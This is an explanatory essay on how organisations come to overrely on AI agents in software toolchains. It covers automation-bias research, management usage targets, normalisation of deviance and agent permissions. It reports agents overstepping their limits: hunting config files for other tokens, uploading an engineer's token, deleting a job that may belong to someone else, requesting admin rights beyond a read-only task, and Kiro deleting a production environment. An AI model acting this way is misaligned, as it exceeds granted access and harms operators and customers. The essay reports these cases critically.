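# Overreliance on AI agents in software toolchains: how organisations come to trust them with critical operations

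## Toolchains, agents and what overreliance means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools as well as producing text. It edits files, runs commands and calls other services. Organisations now use agents in their software toolchains, the linked systems that take a software change from an idea to live use. Some operations in a toolchain are critical, meaning that a mistake can take down a service or destroy customers' data. Overreliance means relying on an agent more than its reliability at the task warrants. Psychologists studied the same problem in cockpits and control rooms decades before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from their work.

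### One change, from request to rollback

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop rounds discounts the wrong way, so some customers pay a penny too much. Someone reports the fault in an issue, a kind of ticket, in the repository, which stores the shop's code and the history of every change to it. A developer creates a branch (a separate line of work on the code), corrects the rounding, and saves the correction as a commit with a short message explaining it. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the shared code. The pull request shows the changed lines, called the diff, and a colleague reads them and approves or objects. Automated tests run the code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

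If all is well, the developer merges the change and deploys it, often to a staging copy first and then to production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. Monitoring software then tracks error rates and response times. If they get worse, an engineer rolls the software back to its previous version.

An agent can now work at each of these stages. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's repositories, sells one called Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can research a repository, draw up a plan and change code on a branch, and it handles the branch, commit messages and uploading by itself. A developer can start it by assigning it an issue, as they would a colleague. GitHub says the agent then opens a pull request and asks for a review when it finishes.

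The default settings require human involvement at the review stage. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that the agent's pull requests begin as drafts and need a person's approval before merging, and that automated workflows wait until someone clicks to start them. The developer who requested the change cannot approve it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* limits this last rule to repositories that require approvals, where the requester's approval does not count toward the required number. In other repositories, the rule does not provide a second reader. An organisation can also have an agent do the reviewing, which further reduces the person's role.

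Microsoft offers an agent for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services running after code has been merged. In a demonstration Microsoft published, the agent responds to a slow release by swapping the previous version back in, then posts a note to the team and files an issue. The demonstration shows the swap at 5:04 and a healthy service at about 5:30. The slow version contains a deliberate delay that raises response times from about 50 milliseconds to about 1,500, so swapping versions does fix the problem. The demonstration shows that an agent can handle the whole process from monitoring to rollback, but it provides little evidence of how often the agent would choose the right remedy for a fault nobody had planted.

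These examples of delegation differ in what they leave the person to do. A developer using an assistant that suggests code still makes the branch, judges each suggestion while thinking about the problem, and writes up the result. An agent that submits whole changes does all of that out of sight, and the person first sees the work as a finished diff. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, starts at the point where the tests pass and a reviewer is reading a compact diff. The record may still not establish whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. More broadly, she argues that the agent is one component of a system that includes the tests, the permissions and the review screen, so an apparent failure of the model may have begun elsewhere.

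An agent that operates live infrastructure goes further, because its actions affect customers immediately. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two ways to set up such an agent. In review mode, the agent might report that a production service is short of memory, propose a restart that may interrupt it for 30 to 60 seconds, and wait for someone to press "Approve" or "Deny". In autonomous mode, the agent restarts the service and the person reads about it afterwards. Microsoft explains that the agent's permissions, which are set separately, determine which resources it can access. These permissions matter a good deal because the agent can carry out any action available through the command line of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

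### When reliance becomes overreliance

Heavy use of an agent does not prove overreliance. Suppose two teams each merge 95 of every 100 changes their agent submits. In the first team, 95 of the changes are sound and reviewers reject the five bad ones. In the second, only 80 are sound, and the team merges 15 bad ones as well. Only the second team relies on its agent too much, although the merge rates are identical. Telling the teams apart requires knowing how many changes were sound, which is harder to find out than how many were merged. The result also applies only to the kind of task assessed. A good record of fixing rounding errors is little evidence that the same agent can safely restructure a customer database.

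This weakens some common advice. Microsoft suggests starting in review mode, watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switching to autonomous mode wherever the team consistently approves them. The caution is sensible, and the same guidance keeps security alerts under review. But an approval is evidence that a recommendation was right only if the person checked it. If the team approved recommendations for a month without reading them, the approvals would show only how much it relied on the agent.

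Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for how reliance on automation can go wrong. *Use* is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. (In AI policy, "misuse" usually means using a system to do harm, but the older sense involves no bad intent.) *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the automation doesn't do. Abuse can lead operators into both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to put all the blame on them.

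They trace disuse mainly to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when real problems are rare. If one code change in a thousand is dangerous, a scanner that catches every dangerous change and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones raises about 50 false alarms for each real one. A developer who understandably stops reading the alarms will miss the dangerous change.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives real cases of people trusting automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. An organisation that reacts to one bad incident by banning agents from work they do well has gone from trusting them too much to trusting them too little.

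One route to overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to discount contrary evidence or fail to look for it. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when an engineer approves a proposed restart even though the logs show that the disk is full, which a restart will not fix. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a reviewer approves code with a security hole because the scanner reported nothing.

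People can make these errors in different states of mind. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which users don't check easily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they follow the system despite knowing of contrary evidence. The article likens the weak form to complacency, which means failing to monitor automation adequately when it seems to be working. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental research, finds that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

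### The flight-simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a founding experiment in this field, which compared people performing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same study in enough detail to follow step by step.

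Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target on a screen, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The students met 100 events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

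On the six events that the aid passed over, the aided participants missed 2.44 on average, or 41%. The unaided group missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. On the six wrong instructions the aided participants obeyed 3.92 times on average, about 65%, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. (Skitka's discussion credits the aided group with 65% accuracy on the silent events, but her own mean works out at 59%, and the press account in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) also gives 41% missed.)

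The abstract of the 1999 paper states that unaided participants outperformed aided ones. That claim needs qualification, because over all 100 events the aided group did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Aided participants averaged about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, about two fewer where it was silent and about four fewer where it was wrong, a net gain of about five. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how much harm the errors do. The advantage would disappear if a mistake on the twelve events where the aid failed did roughly twice the harm of an ordinary miss. Every event counted the same in the simulator, but in a toolchain a wrong rounding rule and a deleted database do different amounts of harm.

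Skitka's aided participants underestimated the aid but still made errors by relying on it. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. In a simulated flight that Aviation Today describes, virtually all of the professional pilots shut down an engine on a false fire message, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking engineers whether they trust their agent is therefore a poor way to find out whether they overrely on it, and what they do when the agent is wrong is much better evidence.

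Adding a second person made no measurable difference to omission or commission errors when Skitka tested 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no measurable difference either, nor did training that told participants they must verify. Explaining the two errors beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not change omission errors. The second student had arithmetic problems to work through at the same time, which perhaps resembles the situation of a busy colleague. Even so, the results should not be used as a failure rate for code review, because the participants were students pressing buttons under time pressure, with an aid that failed twelve times in little more than an hour.

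### Losing the skill to step in

Agents that work well may go wrong far less often than that, but Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that part of the problem grows as failures become rarer. She was writing about the control of industrial processes such as chemical plants, where designers automated the routine work and left the operator to watch the machinery and take over when something went wrong.

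Bainbridge argues that manual skill fades when people stop using it, and so does knowledge, since what people can recall depends on how often they have needed it. An expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may in effect have become a novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than average. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called on suddenly has no time to do this. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

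Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd to ask operators to certify a computer's decisions if the company installed it because it decides better than they do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

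This argument rests on experience of process control, with some studies cited, and not all of it applies to software. Code doesn't change while it is being reviewed, so a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a diff, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds. The argument applies better to an engineer woken at night by an alert after months in which an agent has handled every incident. That engineer must work out both what is wrong with the service and what the agent has already done to it.

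There is some direct evidence from medicine that skills erode when people use AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without assistance fell by about 6% within months after AI support was introduced. The report describes research on lost skills as young and in need of further support.

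### Evidence from AI tools, and what would count as proof

Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with AI tools, citing evidence from highly automated tasks and from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they held favourable attitudes toward AI. The effort finding matters for toolchains because approving a pull request takes a click, while disputing it may take an hour. The possible remedies they list include giving users accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly before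 they accept its answer.

But annotation is quite different from software engineering, and there is little research on present-day workplaces. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies and described research on modern AI-driven settings as limited.

The annotation study compares people who all had suggestions, so it shows what makes them correct fewer errors. It does not show how many errors they would have made without suggestions, and a claim of automation bias depends on that. Skitka and her colleagues could say that the aid made people less vigilant because they had 40 people facing the same silent events without one. Without that group, the 41% might only mean that the gauges were hard to watch. The 65% for wrong instructions has no such comparison group, and Skitka offers it as a descriptive baseline. A 

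comparison of this kind is possible. In a separate study that Aviation Today mentions, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who had paper checklists.

The same holds for code. A reviewer who approves an agent's pull request containing a serious fault has missed an error. But reviewers also missed faults in one another's code before agents wrote any, so showing that the agent made this reviewer less careful requires a comparison with similar reviewers who see the same fault without the agent's help or its name on the change. Without such a comparison group, an experiment on programmers can show how often they miss faults, but not whether automation bias is the cause. If people overlook a type of fault equally often with and without an agent, warning them about overreliance will achieve very little, but a test that catches the fault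 may help a lot.

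## How management targets and early successes bring agents into production

Large software companies have often adopted AI by order of the chief executive. Managers then choose a metric to track whether engineers comply. Agents tend to get access to production later, not through the order itself but in small steps as they do well and people get used to them, and it can be hard to tell afterwards who decided to grant it.

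### Orders from the top

In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation". Teams that wanted more people had to show why they could not do the work with AI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs*. Shopify also added questions about AI use to its performance reviews. Lütke left employees to teach themselves but asked them to share what they learned and promised time for AI in the monthly business reviews.

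Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, went further. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had bought licences for two AI coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and heard that it might take several quarters to get every engineer set up. He gave them until the end of the week. Engineers who missed the deadline had to explain why at a Saturday meeting, and Armstrong fired some who had no good reason. He told the story on a podcast, which *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* covered in August 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Armstrong had asked engineers only to set up the tools, and had said they didn't need to use them daily until the company had done some training. But engineers who have seen colleagues fired for not setting up a tool are unlikely to leave it unused.

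Neither order, as reported, gave agents new permissions, but Shopify's hiring rule may affect how closely people check agents' work. A team that cannot get another engineer has to produce more with agents and has nobody extra to review the result.

### Counting tokens

The easiest way to measure AI use is to count tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes and that vendors charge for. If the online shop whose checkout page rounds discounts the wrong way rewards token use, a developer who corrects the rule by hand in five minutes gets no credit, while one who runs an agent on the same problem three times scores well.

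An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by token use, based on data about more than 85,000 employees. It listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost about $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta presumably pays much less. These details come from the news site The Information and from Gergely Orosz (2026) in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Orosz confirmed that Meta removed the leaderboard in April 2026, one day after The Information published the figures. Engineers at Meta told him that the top-ranked employees were producing throwaway work, and that this was obvious from their prompts.

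A Microsoft engineer who worried about job security told Gergely Orosz how to look busy on the company's dashboards. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it prototype features that nobody intended to build, and gave it tasks that were quicker to do by hand. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend of $170 a month across two tools. Some looked up colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

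Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Employees built KiroRank, a dashboard that ranked people by their activity on Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. The company told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* on 12 May. One employee admitted to cheating after managers complained that they used AI too little, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*.

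Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May 2026, according to *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The company described it as an unofficial trial version that was never meant to promote AI use for its own sake. Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that it neither requires teams to use AI tools nor tracks their use. That statement is hard to reconcile with a target of 80% weekly use, even if Amazon measures tokens only to understand costs, as it says.

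Goodhart's law describes what went wrong in these cases: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Before the leaderboards, a developer who used a lot of tokens had probably found something useful to do with them, so a manager could learn something from the count. Once people think the count affects their standing, they raise it in whatever way takes the least effort, and the manager can no longer tell useful work from padding.

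Engineers who pad their usage figures with prototypes that nobody ships waste money, but they do not directly endanger production. The indirect danger is that an executive who sees usage rising may conclude that engineers find the agent reliable, when some of them use it because they are afraid not to.

### Counting output or results

Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, argues that companies should rank engineers by how much they produce. He says in an interview that the computing is clearly worth the money if engineers can ship three times as much (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so Wu has an interest in the matter, but he is right that output is closer than token use to what a company wants.

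Output might mean merged pull requests, lines of code, or the share of code that AI writes. Armstrong claimed in August 2025 that AI wrote about a third of Coinbase's code, and he wanted half by the end of the quarter. This is the company's own figure, and it is unclear what counts as AI-written, since an engineer might accept a suggestion and then rewrite most of it. The share also doesn't measure whether anyone read the code. Coinbase could reach 50% by having AI write more boilerplate, the repetitive code that every program needs, without changing how it writes anything important. By May 2026 Armstrong also said that AI let engineers ship in days what had once taken longer, according to Fortune (2026), but that too is an executive's account of his own policy.

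A team at the online shop with a target for merged pull requests can split its rounding fix into four pull requests. It can also merge faster by reading less of the code, which is worse. Replacing a token target with a merge target, as Wu's argument suggests, could make production less safe, because it would encourage people to skip review instead of running the agent unnecessarily. This is inferred from the incentives, as there is much less reporting on how people game merge counts than on how they game token counts.

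Ankit Jain, founder of the company The Hangar, says in LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) that AI output takes little effort to generate but a lot of effort for people to review, so rewarding more of it shifts work onto reviewers. LeadDev also reports a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. It found that human bottlenecks after the coding stage keep much of the extra code from becoming extra shipped software. This gives managers judged on output a reason to see review as the obstacle.

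Jain would pair every measure of activity with one of quality, such as how often AI-assisted changes cause faults or need to be undone. That should expose a team that merges changes without reading them, at least once the faults appear. He also proposes replacing the token dashboard with a single question: what fraction of changes reach production without a person having to work them out again from scratch? A team could raise that fraction by writing better tests, but also by no longer trying to understand the changes.

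Results for customers are harder to fake. The shop could track how many customers pay the right price, how often the checkout fails and how long repairs take. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, reports that Starburst, a data company, ignores token counts and judges its AI tools by development speed and the time taken to resolve incidents, its usual measures of software delivery. Conaway writes for DORA, a research programme on how software teams perform.

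Judging an agent by results is difficult because they arrive late and have many causes. If checkout failures fall after an online shop adopts an agent, the cause might be the agent, a new payment provider or a quiet month. Engineers could also make the figures look better by classing an outage as minor or closing an incident before fixing it. A rare disaster may not happen in a given quarter, so a few months of good results are weak evidence about the worst an agent might do.

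Companies seem to keep measuring AI by token use even though they know it is a poor measure. In the survey that LeadDev reported in August 2026, 58% of respondents said that their organisation measures the impact of AI this way, and 57% called it ineffective for judging real value. Amazon has moved to measuring what it calls "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as AI-generated code that is actually useful. This is closer to measuring output, but it depends on who decides what is useful.

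### The case for mandates

A company that measures AI use badly may still be right to encourage it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Amazon's situation did not sound healthy, but he also said that most people will not try something new without an incentive. DORA's research found that about 30% of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all, according to Conaway. Some of them may be right about their own work. Others are probably guilty of disuse, which also does harm, for example by delaying features, but incident reports don't record those delays.

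A second argument for mandates is that the gains come only with practice. Lütke wrote in his memo that using AI well is not an obvious skill and that many people give up when their first prompt does not return what they wanted. If he is right, an engineer who tries an agent for one afternoon mostly concludes that it is bad at the job. A fair trial takes longer than many people will volunteer for, especially when their existing method works.

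Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*. They interviewed 54 developers at a large software company in 27 pairs. The members of each pair came from the same team and matched in role, seniority and main programming language, but one used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over two months, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on a median of 5.5.

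One infrequent user let an agent change 15 files, got compilation errors, and went back to doing the work by hand. A teammate also struggled at first, typing short phrases as if into a search engine, but learned to explain the goal, what they had tried and how it had failed. The two worked in much the same conditions, so the codebase alone does not explain the difference. Pressure from management can help people get past these early difficulties. Another infrequent user planned to try the tool again because management had been sending more messages about it.

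Usage tracking also has practical benefits. Conaway, who is mostly critical of leaderboards, accepts that they can identify heavy users with good methods to teach. Shopify built an early leaderboard, and its head of engineering told Gergely Orosz that he looks into what the top spenders are doing. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. The company also cuts off a person's access if their spending jumps within a day, which has caught runaway agents and exposed infrastructure faults.

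Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, says that his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is five to ten times as productive as a result. This is an executive's estimate for one exceptional person, so it is weak evidence of what a mandate would do for everyone else.

### The productivity pressure paradox

The developers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed also described how a mandate to use AI tools can prevent the gains managers expect from it. Managers pay for the tools and expect code sooner, so deadlines get tighter and developers have less time to learn the tools. They then fall back on the methods they know. Miller and colleagues call this the productivity pressure paradox. One developer called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because getting better at prompting would lower productivity before raising it.

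Interviewees said it helped to have time set aside for learning and to see demonstrations on their team's own work. On one team, a colleague shared a screen and used the agent to build the kind of component the team often needed, and both developers interviewed from that team found this valuable. Being told to "use AI" without such an example mostly annoyed people.

The paradox Miller and colleagues describe leads to too little use. It can lead to overreliance when the company also counts usage, because developers then look bad if they fall back on their old methods. A developer who has had no time to learn the tool but has a minimum to meet must hand it work anyway, with little practice at noticing where it goes wrong. Miller and colleagues did not study that combination. They interviewed volunteers at one company that was keen on AI, and they say their design does not support causal claims.

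Some organisations avoid the problem by refusing to score individuals. Conaway argues that individual scores are harmful because people who fear for their jobs inflate their numbers and keep their best prompts to themselves. Conaway would prefer to measure token use by team, application or kind of task.

 

Counting by team does not remove competition, though. Salesforce teams compete on a leaderboard for small trophies, and one employee said people definitely pay attention to it, according to 404 Media's *Salesforce’s Internal AI Leaderboard Has Teams Competing for Little Trophies*. Team figures also don't show when one engineer never got started, so a manager has to find that out by talking to people.

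### How trust grows without a decision

Suppose the online shop lets its agent deploy small fixes, and an engineer checks each one. If the engineer finds nothing wrong in 200 deployments, the shop may be tempted to conclude that the agent is safe and the check is a waste of time.

A run of 200 deployments without a serious fault is limited evidence of an agent's reliability. If every deployment has the same probability *p* of a serious fault, independently of the others, the chance of 200 in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^200. An agent that causes a serious fault once in every 500 deployments on average therefore has about a 67% chance of a clean record after 200. That chance falls below 5% only when the fault rate is above about 1.5%, and even a rate of 1.5% may be far too high for a critical operation.

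Even this calculation favours the agent, because it assumes that the engineer would have caught any fault and that the next 200 deployments will resemble the last 200. They may not if the team gives the agent harder jobs or the vendor changes the underlying model.

Early success on benchmarks can also mislead buyers. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon researchers found that settings such as time limits and network capacity could move an agent's score by 5 to 10 percentage points without any change to the model.

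The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how organisations come to misread this kind of record in her work on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She called the process the normalisation of deviance. As *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account, engineers had openly documented damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. But the shuttles kept coming back, and the organisation gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable.

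The burden of proof also shifted. Managers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but by the eve of the launch, the engineers who feared that cold would make the seals fail had to show that it was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan thought the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

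The same thing could happen at the shop without anyone breaking a rule in bad faith. One Friday, with a release due, an engineer lets the agent deploy a fix unchecked. Nothing goes wrong, so the next person in a hurry has a precedent. A few months later most fixes go out this way, and an engineer who wants to check one has to explain the delay. Microsoft advises switching an agent to autonomous mode after weeks of consistent approvals, which at least requires someone to decide to make the change.

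Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed an explanation in 1997 for why such changes tend to run in one direction. In his model, people can vary how they work within three limits. The organisation loses too much money if they cross the first, the workload becomes unacceptable if they cross the second, and an accident happens if they cross the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first limit, and staff save effort to stay away from the second. Both pressures push the work towards the third limit, which people often cannot see until they cross it.

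Extra layers of protection can hide the drift, because dropping one has no visible effect while the others still work. At the shop, a reviewer might skim a change because the tests passed, while the person responsible for the tests assumes that a reviewer reads everything. Each saves time without knowing how much the other has stopped checking.

Pressure to limit AI spending may add to this. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, and in June it capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month, according to Rogelberg. A second agent that reviews the first one's code also uses tokens, so a team under such a cap might save money by dropping it.

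Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, applied Vaughan's idea to software long before agents arrived, using anecdotes from a career in the industry to argue that software companies routinely come to tolerate bad practices. The security researcher Johann Rehberger extended the idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) discussed in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Willison worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. He wondered whether anyone would take the problem seriously before an attack caused economic harm that made headlines.

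Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to companies that develop AI, comparing them with NASA, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and Boeing. They recommend treating earlier deployments as precedent rather than proof of safety, and asking for fresh evidence with each more capable system. This advice also applies to companies that use agents.

They argue by analogy, and the cases they chose ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift operates but not how often it ends in failure. Organisations also drop checks that really were useless, and nobody investigates those decisions because nothing goes wrong. Before dropping a check that has found no faults, a team could plant a few and see whether it catches them. If it misses them all, its clean record was never good evidence that there were no faults to find.

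### From a target to a skipped check

There is good evidence that usage targets change behaviour, since employees at several companies have admitted, mostly anonymously, to inflating their numbers. The evidence that targets make production code worse is much weaker. An unnamed developer at Meta told Gergely Orosz that some serious incidents looked like the result of careless AI code generation by someone more concerned with volume than quality, but this is one person's impression. Conaway thinks developers with an incentive to maximise output are likely to accept poor code without rigorous review, but gives no measurements.

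*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, finds that experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each action. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder. Anthropic interprets this as steadily growing trust, but notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply be changing a setting they never liked.

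Unlike Vaughan, Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. It bases this partly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. An agent that fails half the time can be worth using if someone checks the result, but the estimate gives little reason to stop checking.

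*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use agents in their work, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers also work. Instead of fully checking the code, some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers concluded that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which fits Rasmussen's idea that people save effort. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of reviewing agents' code, but not to management targets.

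None of these studies tracks a team from when a target is announced to when the team drops a check, so the connection between the two is an inference. To test it, researchers would need to compare similar teams with and without a target, recording how long reviewers spend on each change and how many planted faults they catch, before the target and for some months after it.

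## Giving an agent access and deciding what it must ask for

Before the online shop's agent can deploy its rounding fix, someone has to give it an account. The repository, the cloud service and the database each check the credential that comes with a command, such as a password or an access token, and carry out whatever that credential permits, without checking whether the command is a good idea. An organisation must therefore decide whose identity the agent uses, what its credentials permit, whether it can reach production from its test environment, and which actions need a person's approval.

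### Whose identity the agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an engineer's identity. An agent running on her laptop can often use the logins already stored there, with no extra setup. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent hit a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

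Borrowed permissions also cause trouble because companies write many of their rules for people. Suppose the shop lets senior engineers delete a production server, since one of them may have to in an emergency, but expects them to ring a colleague first. An engineer knows to make the call, but the cloud service checks only whether her role allows deletion. An agent using her credential can therefore delete the server without ringing anyone or bypassing any access control.

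Giving the agent its own account solves some of this. The organisation can grant the agent fewer permissions than any engineer has, withdraw them without locking a person out, and tell from the logs which actions the agent took.

Giving an agent its own account can defeat a rule that requires two people for each change. If a developer asks the agent for a change and then approves it, the repository records an author and an approver, although only one person took part. The ordinary ban on approving your own work would have applied if the agent had opened the pull request under the developer's name. Where GitHub's rule against counting the requester's approval applies, it prevents the developer from being the only reviewer.

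### What its credentials permit

Narrow permissions limit the harm an agent can do when it guesses wrong. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user told an agent "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else. A credential that worked only on the user's own jobs would have prevented the agent from deleting anyone else's.

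Agents may also try to use more access than a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check stopped it. Engineers in a hurry do the same, because a broad role is much less likely to fail halfway through a job.

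Narrow access scopes slow agents down. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it was to request missing credentials or access. Each of these stops gives someone a reason to widen the agent's access, and nothing visibly goes wrong when they do.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025 an agent with too much access interrupted a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its account. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

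According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. Employees also described another incident, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

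Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the disruption had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer had inquired about the interruption. An AWS spokesperson told The Decoder that the region was in mainland China. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called this a problem of access control, not AI autonomy.

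The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and it does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that there had been a second event, in another part of Amazon.

### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a manual action. In one sense this is clearly true, because AWS's systems would also have allowed an engineer with the same role to delete the environment. Correcting the role's permissions protects against this mistake whether an agent or a person makes it.

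An ordinary script may have been less likely than Kiro to cause the interruption, because a script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that step into it, and that person had a chance to think about the consequences. According to the Financial Times, Kiro itself chose deletion as the way to do the work. Engineers who give an agent a problem like this have not necessarily agreed to every method that their credentials allow. A permission that no engineer would have used in years may therefore become dangerous as soon as an agent has it.

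Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Showing that they are no more common would require comparing how often engineers and agents with similar permissions make destructive changes on similar tasks. Amazon's statements include no such figures, and two incidents that employees described to a newspaper are not enough to calculate a rate.

After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder argues that adding safeguards only then is hard to reconcile with blaming the user. That is not conclusive, since a company might sensibly add a second reviewer after a purely human mistake. But if one engineer's role had been the whole problem, correcting that role would have fixed it. The wider requirement suggests that AWS found a gap in its procedures, and "user error" is a poor description of a gap that let a single engineer,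 or any agent using that engineer's permissions, change production without a second person's approval.

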